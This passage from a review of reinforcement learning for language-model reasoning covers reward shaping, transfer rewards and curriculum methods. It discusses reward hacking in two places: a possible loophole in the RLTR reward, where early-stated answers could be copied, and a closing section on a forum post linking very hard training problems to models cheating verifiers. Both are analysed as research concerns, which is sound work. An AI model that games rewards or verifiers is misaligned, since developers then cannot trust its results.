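Alam and Rastogi looked at whether the scheduling model followed the standard method, which starts by sorting the activities by finish time. The model often began with a list it described as "sorted" this way. After training on sequences, that list was exactly right only about 2% of the time, even though the model found the correct schedule at least once in 256 tries for about 60% of the problems. They conclude that the schedule doesn't reliably depend on the list. The model may still have used a sound method, because one can also solve the problem by repeatedly looking for the next activity to finish, without sorting the whole list.

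When the model was rewarded only for sorting the activities, its accuracy on both answers and sequences fell to nearly zero. It gave the whole sorted list as its final answer and never removed the overlapping activities. An equal mixture of the answer, sequence and sorting rewards brought accuracy back to the level reached with the sequence reward, but the model got no better at sorting on new problems.

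They also tried training with the sorting reward first, then switching to the answer reward after 10, 20 or 30 updates. The model recovered when the switch came after 10 updates. Recovery was much harder after 20, and after 30 the model made no progress even on its training problems. This is probably because once a model gives the full list every time, its GRPO groups contain no right answers for the answer reward to reinforce.

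The theory of shaping suggests that the problem arose because the model received a reward for reaching a subgoal, sorting the list, and never lost it. If sorting the list instead raised a potential from 0 to 1, the model would gain 1 for sorting and lose 1 on finishing, so a response that sorted and stopped would gain nothing overall.

A final test asked how predictable the subsequence answers were. Alam and Rastogi computed simple features of each list, such as its length, its longest unbroken rise and how often a later number exceeds an earlier one. They then trained a standard statistical model to predict the language model's answer from these features. R² measures the fit, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average:

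| Reward | R² on new lists | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No training | −0.002 | 2.75 |
| Answer | 0.741 | 0.27 |
| Exact sequence | 0.781 | 0.29 |
| Prefix | 0.841 | 0.23 |
| Answer and format | 0.867 | 0.21 |

They read this as a sign that training strengthened rules of thumb. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the features also include the results of several approximate solution methods, some of which come close to the true length. The regression would therefore also easily predict the answers of a model that solved every puzzle properly. It does show that the trained models' answers depend systematically on the list, while the untrained model's answers hardly did. Showing that the models rely on a rule of thumb would require lists where the rule and the correct method give different answers.

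### Reasoning that another model can finish

Reinforcement learning with transferable reward (RLTR) needs neither step labels nor a trained scorer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's response at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and have a smaller model try to finish it. If the smaller model gets the right answer, the first model earns a transfer reward of 1. It earns only 0.1 for its own right answer, plus a format reward.

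They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 MATH problems, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to finish the solutions:

| Measure | Untrained | RLVR | RLTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, single try | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| MATH-500, majority of 16 | 81.2% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| MATH-500, majority of 64 | 82.6% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| MATH-500, pass@64 | 95.2% | 92.2% | 95.0% |
| AMC 2023, majority of 64 | 60.8% | 61.7% | 67.5% |
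| GPQA (science), single try | 32.4% | 33.0% | 34.8% |

RLTR's single-try gain over RLVR on MATH-500 was small. Its gains were larger in majority votes and in pass@64, where it avoided most of the loss that RLVR often causes. RLTR also learned faster, reaching 76.2% on MATH-500 after 40 steps. RLVR took 100 steps and 2.3 times as much computing power to get there, even when the smaller model's work is counted towards RLTR's total. With Llama 3.1 8B, RLTR scored higher than RLVR on the majority vote of 64 (63.4% to 59.8%) but lower on a single try (45.0% to 50.0%).

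"Transfer" here means transfer between models. The reward measures whether a second model can use the first part of one model's solution to solve the same problem. It doesn't directly measure whether the first model can solve a different kind of problem. GPQA is the only test outside mathematics, and the gain over RLVR there is a modest 1.8 points.

RLTR's reward may also have a loophole. Rewards for causally important reasoning penalise a model for revealing its answer early, but RLTR rewards it for doing so. If a model states its answer in the first third of every response, the smaller model can copy it, however poor the reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that RLTR's advantage held even when the smaller model saw only the first 10% of a response. They take this as a sign that the openings are more informative, but early answers would produce the same result. Deleting the answer from the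 partial solution before giving it to the smaller model would distinguish the two explanations.

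## Does the choice and order of training problems improve transfer?

Well-chosen training problems can let a model learn tasks it failed to learn from richer rewards, but there is little evidence that ordering the same problems from easy to hard helps. A curriculum, a deliberate choice and order of training problems, can have three benefits that are easy to confuse: faster learning, higher scores on problems like those the model practised, and transfer, which means better performance on problems that are harder, newly combined or from another subject.

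### Why difficulty matters

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that a group of G responses contains both is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The formula subtracts the chance that every response is right and the chance that every response is wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, prove that the result is highest when p is one half. With eight responses per group:

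| Success rate on one try | Groups with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

Groups with a more even split of right and wrong responses also give a stronger training signal. If m of the eight responses are right, the advantages of those m responses add up to √(m(8 − m)), which is 2.65 when one is right and 4 when four are.

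A model can therefore make no progress on a hard problem for a long time. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that such problems often stay unsolved for many steps and then abruptly become solvable. This is probably because the first success makes further successes more common, so later groups more often contain both successes and failures.

Problems that the model always solves soon become the majority. In *Composition-RL*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 12,000 MATH problems. The share it solved in all eight responses rose from almost none to over half within 50 steps, then levelled off at about three-quarters. After 250 steps, it still failed every time on only about 5%. Many training programs discard groups of responses with identical rewards, but only after using computing power to generate them. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix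 Conditioning* (2026) proposes starting the model partway through one of its rare wrong responses, at a point from which it reaches the correct answer only about half the time.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), training only on hard problems steadily raised the number of previously unsolvable problems a model could solve within 128 tries. But the model also forgot easier problems, and its overall pass@128 fell. Chen and colleagues found that some newly solvable problems became unsolvable again later in ordinary training.

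### Easy-to-hard schedules

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) sort training problems into trivial, easy, medium and hard levels. They use existing labels, such as the number of moves in a plan, where they can. Otherwise, they have the model answer each problem 20 times and sort the problems by its error rate. Their schedule, E2H, sets how often each level appears at each point in training.

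The simpler version of E2H moves smoothly from mostly trivial problems to mostly hard ones. The other version places the levels at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and moves a point x along it:

x = 3 × (t/T)^β

weight of a level = exp(−(x − level)² / (2σ²))

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, β controls how quickly x moves and σ controls how much the levels mix. Dividing a level's weight by the sum of all the weights gives the chance of picking that level. With β and σ both at 0.5, x reaches 1.5 a quarter of the way through training, when easy and medium problems each have a 49% chance of being picked. By the end, the chance is 88% for hard problems and 12% for medium ones.

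Parashar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Blocksworld (planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks), Countdown and MATH. This table gives its accuracy on problems harder than any in training:

| Training problems | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 0.0% | 6.5% | 20.6% |
| All levels, equally mixed | 2.6–5.3% | 9.2% | 25.7% |
| One level at a time, easy to hard | 0.7% | 12.6% | 25.6% |
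| E2H, smooth shift | 0.0% | 6.4% | 28.6% |
| E2H, moving point (best of three settings) | 7.3% | 19.2% | 27.6% |

Blocksworld has a range because two figures were published. Including easier problems helped on all three tasks, but the schedules had less consistent effects. The settings that gave 19.2% on Countdown gave 0.7% on Blocksworld, which was worse than an equal mixture. The last row uses the best settings for each task, so it overstates what a developer could expect from settings chosen in advance.

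The same study proves that a curriculum can need fewer samples than training directly on the hardest problems, but the proof assumes much of this advantage. In its worked example, the two earlier stages together need 77% as many samples as the last one. The curriculum therefore saves samples only if direct training needs more than 1.77 times as many as the last stage, and the theorem doesn't establish that it does.

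A more controlled comparison found no benefit from ordering the problems by difficulty. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on arithmetic word problems and knights-and-knaves puzzles. Every schedule used the same range of difficulty and the same number of updates, and the tests included harder problems than the training did. On one kind of word problem, the smallest Llama model initially solved 3% of those that took 11 or more steps. After training on problems with one to five steps, it solved 27% of these longer problems with random order and 28% with easy-to-hard order. Hard-to-easy and mixed schedules made no consistent difference either.

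The models transferred what they had learned to longer problems, but the order of the training problems made almost no difference. On the arithmetic tasks, the models could usually solve the easiest problems before training, so a random mixture gave them something to learn from at the start. Mordig and colleagues compared final scores, so their results don't show whether an easy-to-hard order would have helped the models learn faster.

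*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) also found that no order was always best. Stronger models did better with easy-to-hard order on simple tasks, but the reverse often worked better for weaker models or harder tasks. The order of subjects can matter too. In the earlier experiment, a model lost much of its science score when it trained on mathematics last.

### Easy problems that teach the right method

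In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a task that a model never solved at the start. The model gets a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must find the path from the centre to the end of one branch. The graphs had ten branches of ten nodes each.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model nothing. Three methods designed for rare rewards also failed, including two that give credit to individual steps. Those two measure how much a step changes the chance of success, so when the model that estimates this chance never succeeds, every step gets zero credit. Using stronger models to estimate the chance provided some credit but still didn't solve the task.

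The model learned to solve the large graphs from an outcome reward alone when smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes each, replaced half of the training problems. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones, so the method it learned transferred.

Other easy graphs didn't help. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. When the branches were only two nodes long, it could look up the answer in the list of connections, so it never learned to backtrack. In both cases, it solved the easy half of the training problems and failed the rest.

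Difficulty is therefore only part of what makes a training problem useful. The method that earns rewards on easy problems also has to work on the hard ones, which is why adding one-to-one functions helped in Pang and Wang's experiment. A first stage of training can even make the real task harder to learn, as happened when Alam and Rastogi rewarded sorting for too long at the start.

### Revealing part of a solution

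Developers can also make a hard problem easier by showing the model the beginning of a correct solution. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in 1,000 tries. Given the first nine steps, it succeeds half the time.

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, adjust the amount revealed for each problem separately. Their method, AdaBack, works like this:

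1. Keep a range for how much of the solution to reveal, starting at 0–100%.
2. Pick a share at random from the range, show the model that much and have it finish the solution several times.
3. If the average reward is below a threshold, raise the bottom of the range to that share. Otherwise, lower the top to that share and reset the bottom to zero.
4. Repeat when the problem next comes up.

If the model fails with 60% of the solution revealed, it next sees between 60% and 100%. If it then succeeds with 80% revealed, it next sees between 0% and 80%. Occasionally it sees none of the solution, because it will have no help in the test.

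Amani and colleagues first tested AdaBack on a task with 16 input bits. For each input bit, the model writes a bit of its choice, then another that records whether the running total of ones is odd or even. A random guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being entirely right. With AdaBack, a small Llama model learned the task in under 700 iterations. Training the model to imitate solutions and then applying ordinary reinforcement learning taught it only the format. With an earlier method that mixes partial solutions of different lengths, without adapting to the model, it still made mistakes after 16,000 iterations.

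The gains on mathematics were smaller. These are results for a Llama base model with 3 billion parameters:

| Training | GSM8K | GSM8K in base 7 | Two GSM8K problems joined | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 63.7% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 72.7% | 45.4% | 42.7% | 17.7% |
| AdaBack | 73.3% | 43.9% | 49.2% | 19.1% |
| Imitation, then AdaBack | 70.7% | 49.9% | 42.2% | 19.9% |

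The second row is the fairest comparison, because AdaBack also uses written solutions. AdaBack's largest gain over that row is 6.5 points, and it sometimes does slightly worse. The base-7 problems look unlike most of what the model saw in pre-training, but the model then trained on problems of the same kind, so these scores don't measure transfer from the reinforcement learning. AdaBack also didn't help when ordinary reinforcement learning soon solved nearly all the training problems, as happened with an instruction-tuned Llama model on MATH.

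Other methods choose the hint more carefully. Deng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, look for the steps that most change the model's chance of success and have the model fill in missing steps around them. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) tested placing an easier, related problem in the prompt. This raised average accuracy from 0% to 46.9% on 98 mathematics problems that the model had always failed. The model evidently had much of the ability it needed, but the experiment didn't test whether it would still succeed without the extra problem.

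### Adding a teacher at the model's limit

Cai and colleagues designed a curriculum to extend the range of problems a model can solve. One round goes like this:

1. Sample up to 256 responses to each training problem and sort the problems by how many tries the model needs.
2. Have a teacher model write solutions to 20–43 problems near the limit. Some are problems that the model solves only after more than 32 tries, and others are problems that it fails in all 256.
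3. Train the model to imitate those solutions.
4. Run GRPO on a range of difficulty that includes hard problems but still has enough solvable ones.

Each of five models went through three rounds of the curriculum and was tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across all the models, the curriculum made 226 of 538 unsolved test problems solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so 38 problems that the models could solve before must have become unsolvable.

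The study doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the teacher. Ordinary RLVR had no teacher, and Cai and colleagues didn't test the curriculum without a teacher or the teacher's solutions without the curriculum. A few dozen solutions could matter a lot, as they did in the earlier experiment by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues.

Gains on the training problems don't settle this either. After training, Qwen3-8B could solve 44 of the 88 training problems it couldn't solve before, but the teacher had written solutions to as many as 60 such problems. The test gains are better evidence of learning, since the teacher hadn't solved those problems for the model. But before training, Qwen3-8B solved only 12% of the AIME 2025 problems in 256 tries, less than half as many as the older Qwen2.5-7B. That low score suggests a problem with formatting or response length, and some of the test gains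 may come from fixing it. Ordinary RLVR raised the score to 37% and the curriculum raised it to 33%.

### Chaining problems together

*Composition-RL* joins solved problems to make them useful again. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The answer is 7. The second is to simplify an algebraic expression that contains the number 1. The combined problem defines X as the first answer, replaces the 1 with Y and states that Y is 6 less than X. The model has to find X to work out which expression to simplify, but the verifier checks only the final expression.

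This indirectly supervises the steps, because a wrong value for X nearly always leads to a wrong final answer. Only 0.43% of the responses examined reached the right final answer with a wrong value for X. Chaining also reduces the reward for luck. Suppose a flawed method gets each problem right 20% of the time and a sound one 90% of the time. If the two problems are independent, the flawed method solves 4% of pairs and the sound one 81%, so the sound method goes from being 4.5 times as successful to about 20 times. A shortcut that always works on both problems would still earn the full reward.

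The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 12,000 problems of each kind and averaged its scores on six tests:

| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original problems | 28.1% |
| Two problems side by side, with no link | 24.8% |
| Linked pairs, with the first answer supplied | 28.0% |
| Linked pairs | 30.3% |

So having to find and use the intermediate answer seems to matter more than the question's added length. Training on the full set of about 199,000 pairs produced the large gains described earlier on chains of three problems. The models had practised only on single problems or pairs, so those gains are transfer to longer chains.

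Gains outside mathematics were small. Training on pairs raised the 4-billion-parameter model's scores by 2.6 points on GPQA and 2.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro but lost 0.8 on GPQA. All of these models are from the Qwen3 family, so the results may not hold for other families.

Lengthening the chains of problems in stages gave the best results. Training on single problems, then pairs, then chains of three raised the smallest model's average to 36.4%. But each stage continued from the one before, so the model probably had more training in total. Training only on chains of three gave slightly worse results than training on pairs.

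### Learning long computations from short ones

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, explain mathematically why breaking a long problem into short ones can help. They study computations that apply the same rule repeatedly, such as keeping a running total that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Each new state depends only on the previous state and the next input, and the model has to predict the state after T steps.

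Suppose a model has a 50% chance of reaching the right state after 10 steps. A 100-step computation has ten of these 10-step blocks, so the model gets them all right about once in 1,000 attempts. But if a verifier can check the state after each block, the model can retry each block until it succeeds. That takes two tries per block on average, or about 20 block tries for the whole computation.

The full algorithm creates its own curriculum from such blocks. It trains several models on short pieces, concentrating the training of later models on pieces that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their predictions by voting. It then applies the combined model repeatedly to cover the full length. Errors build up, but if each of ten blocks has a 1% error rate, the whole computation fails at most 10% of the time.

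Their main theorem for RLVR says that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of checks needed is at most on the order of

d/ε + d × (T/B) × C_answer + d × C_sequence

Here ε is the final error rate, d measures how complicated the possible rules are, and B is the length of a block. C_answer is 1 divided by the lowest chance that the starting model gets the right state at the end of a block, and C_sequence is 1 divided by the lowest chance that it gets every state in the block right. None of these terms depends on the starting model's chance of solving the full problem, which can be exponentially smaller than its chance of solving a single block.

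The theorem assumes that the rule is deterministic and never changes, that each state contains everything needed for the next step, and that the verifier can check intermediate states. Ordinary answer checks can't check intermediate states. To get around this, AdaBack uses written solutions, and *Composition-RL* uses known answers to the separate problems. The algorithm in the theorem also trains on problems of the same length and kind as those in the test, so the theorem is about how efficiently the model learns rather than transfer.

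*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari, Gershman and Agrawal, 2025), a position paper, proposes starting the curriculum much earlier. It argues that learning to predict text ties a model's reasoning too closely to the material in the text. Models would first learn to reason through reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, in the hope that this ability will carry over once they acquire knowledge. The studies above don't test this proposal because they all start from models that have already learned from text.

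### Which benefit each study measured

| Study | Faster learning | Problems like those in training | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parashar and colleagues | A proof with strong assumptions | Mixed results | Harder problems: mixed results |
| Mordig and colleagues | Not measured | No consistent benefit | Harder problems: no consistent benefit |
| Prakash and Buvanesh | Not measured | Solved a task that began with no successes | Small graphs to large ones: yes |
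| Amani and colleagues | Yes, on the task with bits | Mostly small gains | Not measured |
| Cai and colleagues | Not measured | Solved more mathematics problems, with a teacher's help | Not measured |
| *Composition-RL* | Not measured | Yes | Longer chains: large gains; other subjects: small gains |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | A proof for repeated computations | Not tested | Not tested |

The clearest cases of transfer come from changing which problems the model trains on. When Mordig and colleagues changed only the order of the problems, the benefit disappeared.

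### The cost of training at the edge of competence

The forum post *We need to RL less* argues that very hard training problems make models more likely to cheat. According to the post, the industry prefers problems that a model usually fails on one try but solves within 64. The post argues that a model under this much pressure gives up everything except what the grader rewards. It cites research by Anthropic that linked repeated failure to internal activity resembling desperation, and linked that activity to reward hacking. It proposes training on problems that the model solves in about four tries.

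The post offers no experiment, but arithmetic supports part of its argument. If a model cheats its way past the verifier in 2% of responses and solves the problem properly in 50%, about 4% of its rewards go to cheating. That share rises to two-thirds if it solves the problem properly in only 1% of responses. Models also took far more shortcuts on the harder levels of Helff and colleagues' train puzzles. The argument is much weaker if the verifier can't be fooled, and the post acknowledges that developers also need to fix exploitable environments.

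Using easier problems may be less of a drawback than it seems. When a model solves a problem one time in four, 90% of groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones, compared with 12% when it succeeds one time in 64. But easier problems might teach less that is new, since Zhang, Neubig and Yue found the largest gains just beyond the range of pre-training.

Commenters doubted that developers would accept weaker models. One suggested that developers could avoid the trade-off by training on more, easier tasks. In the commenter's hypothetical example, an easier task teaches a tenth as much but causes only a hundredth as much misbehaviour, so using ten times as many tasks would produce the same ability with a tenth of the misbehaviour. The commenter asked whether anyone had compared training on tasks with success rates of about 25% and 1.5%.
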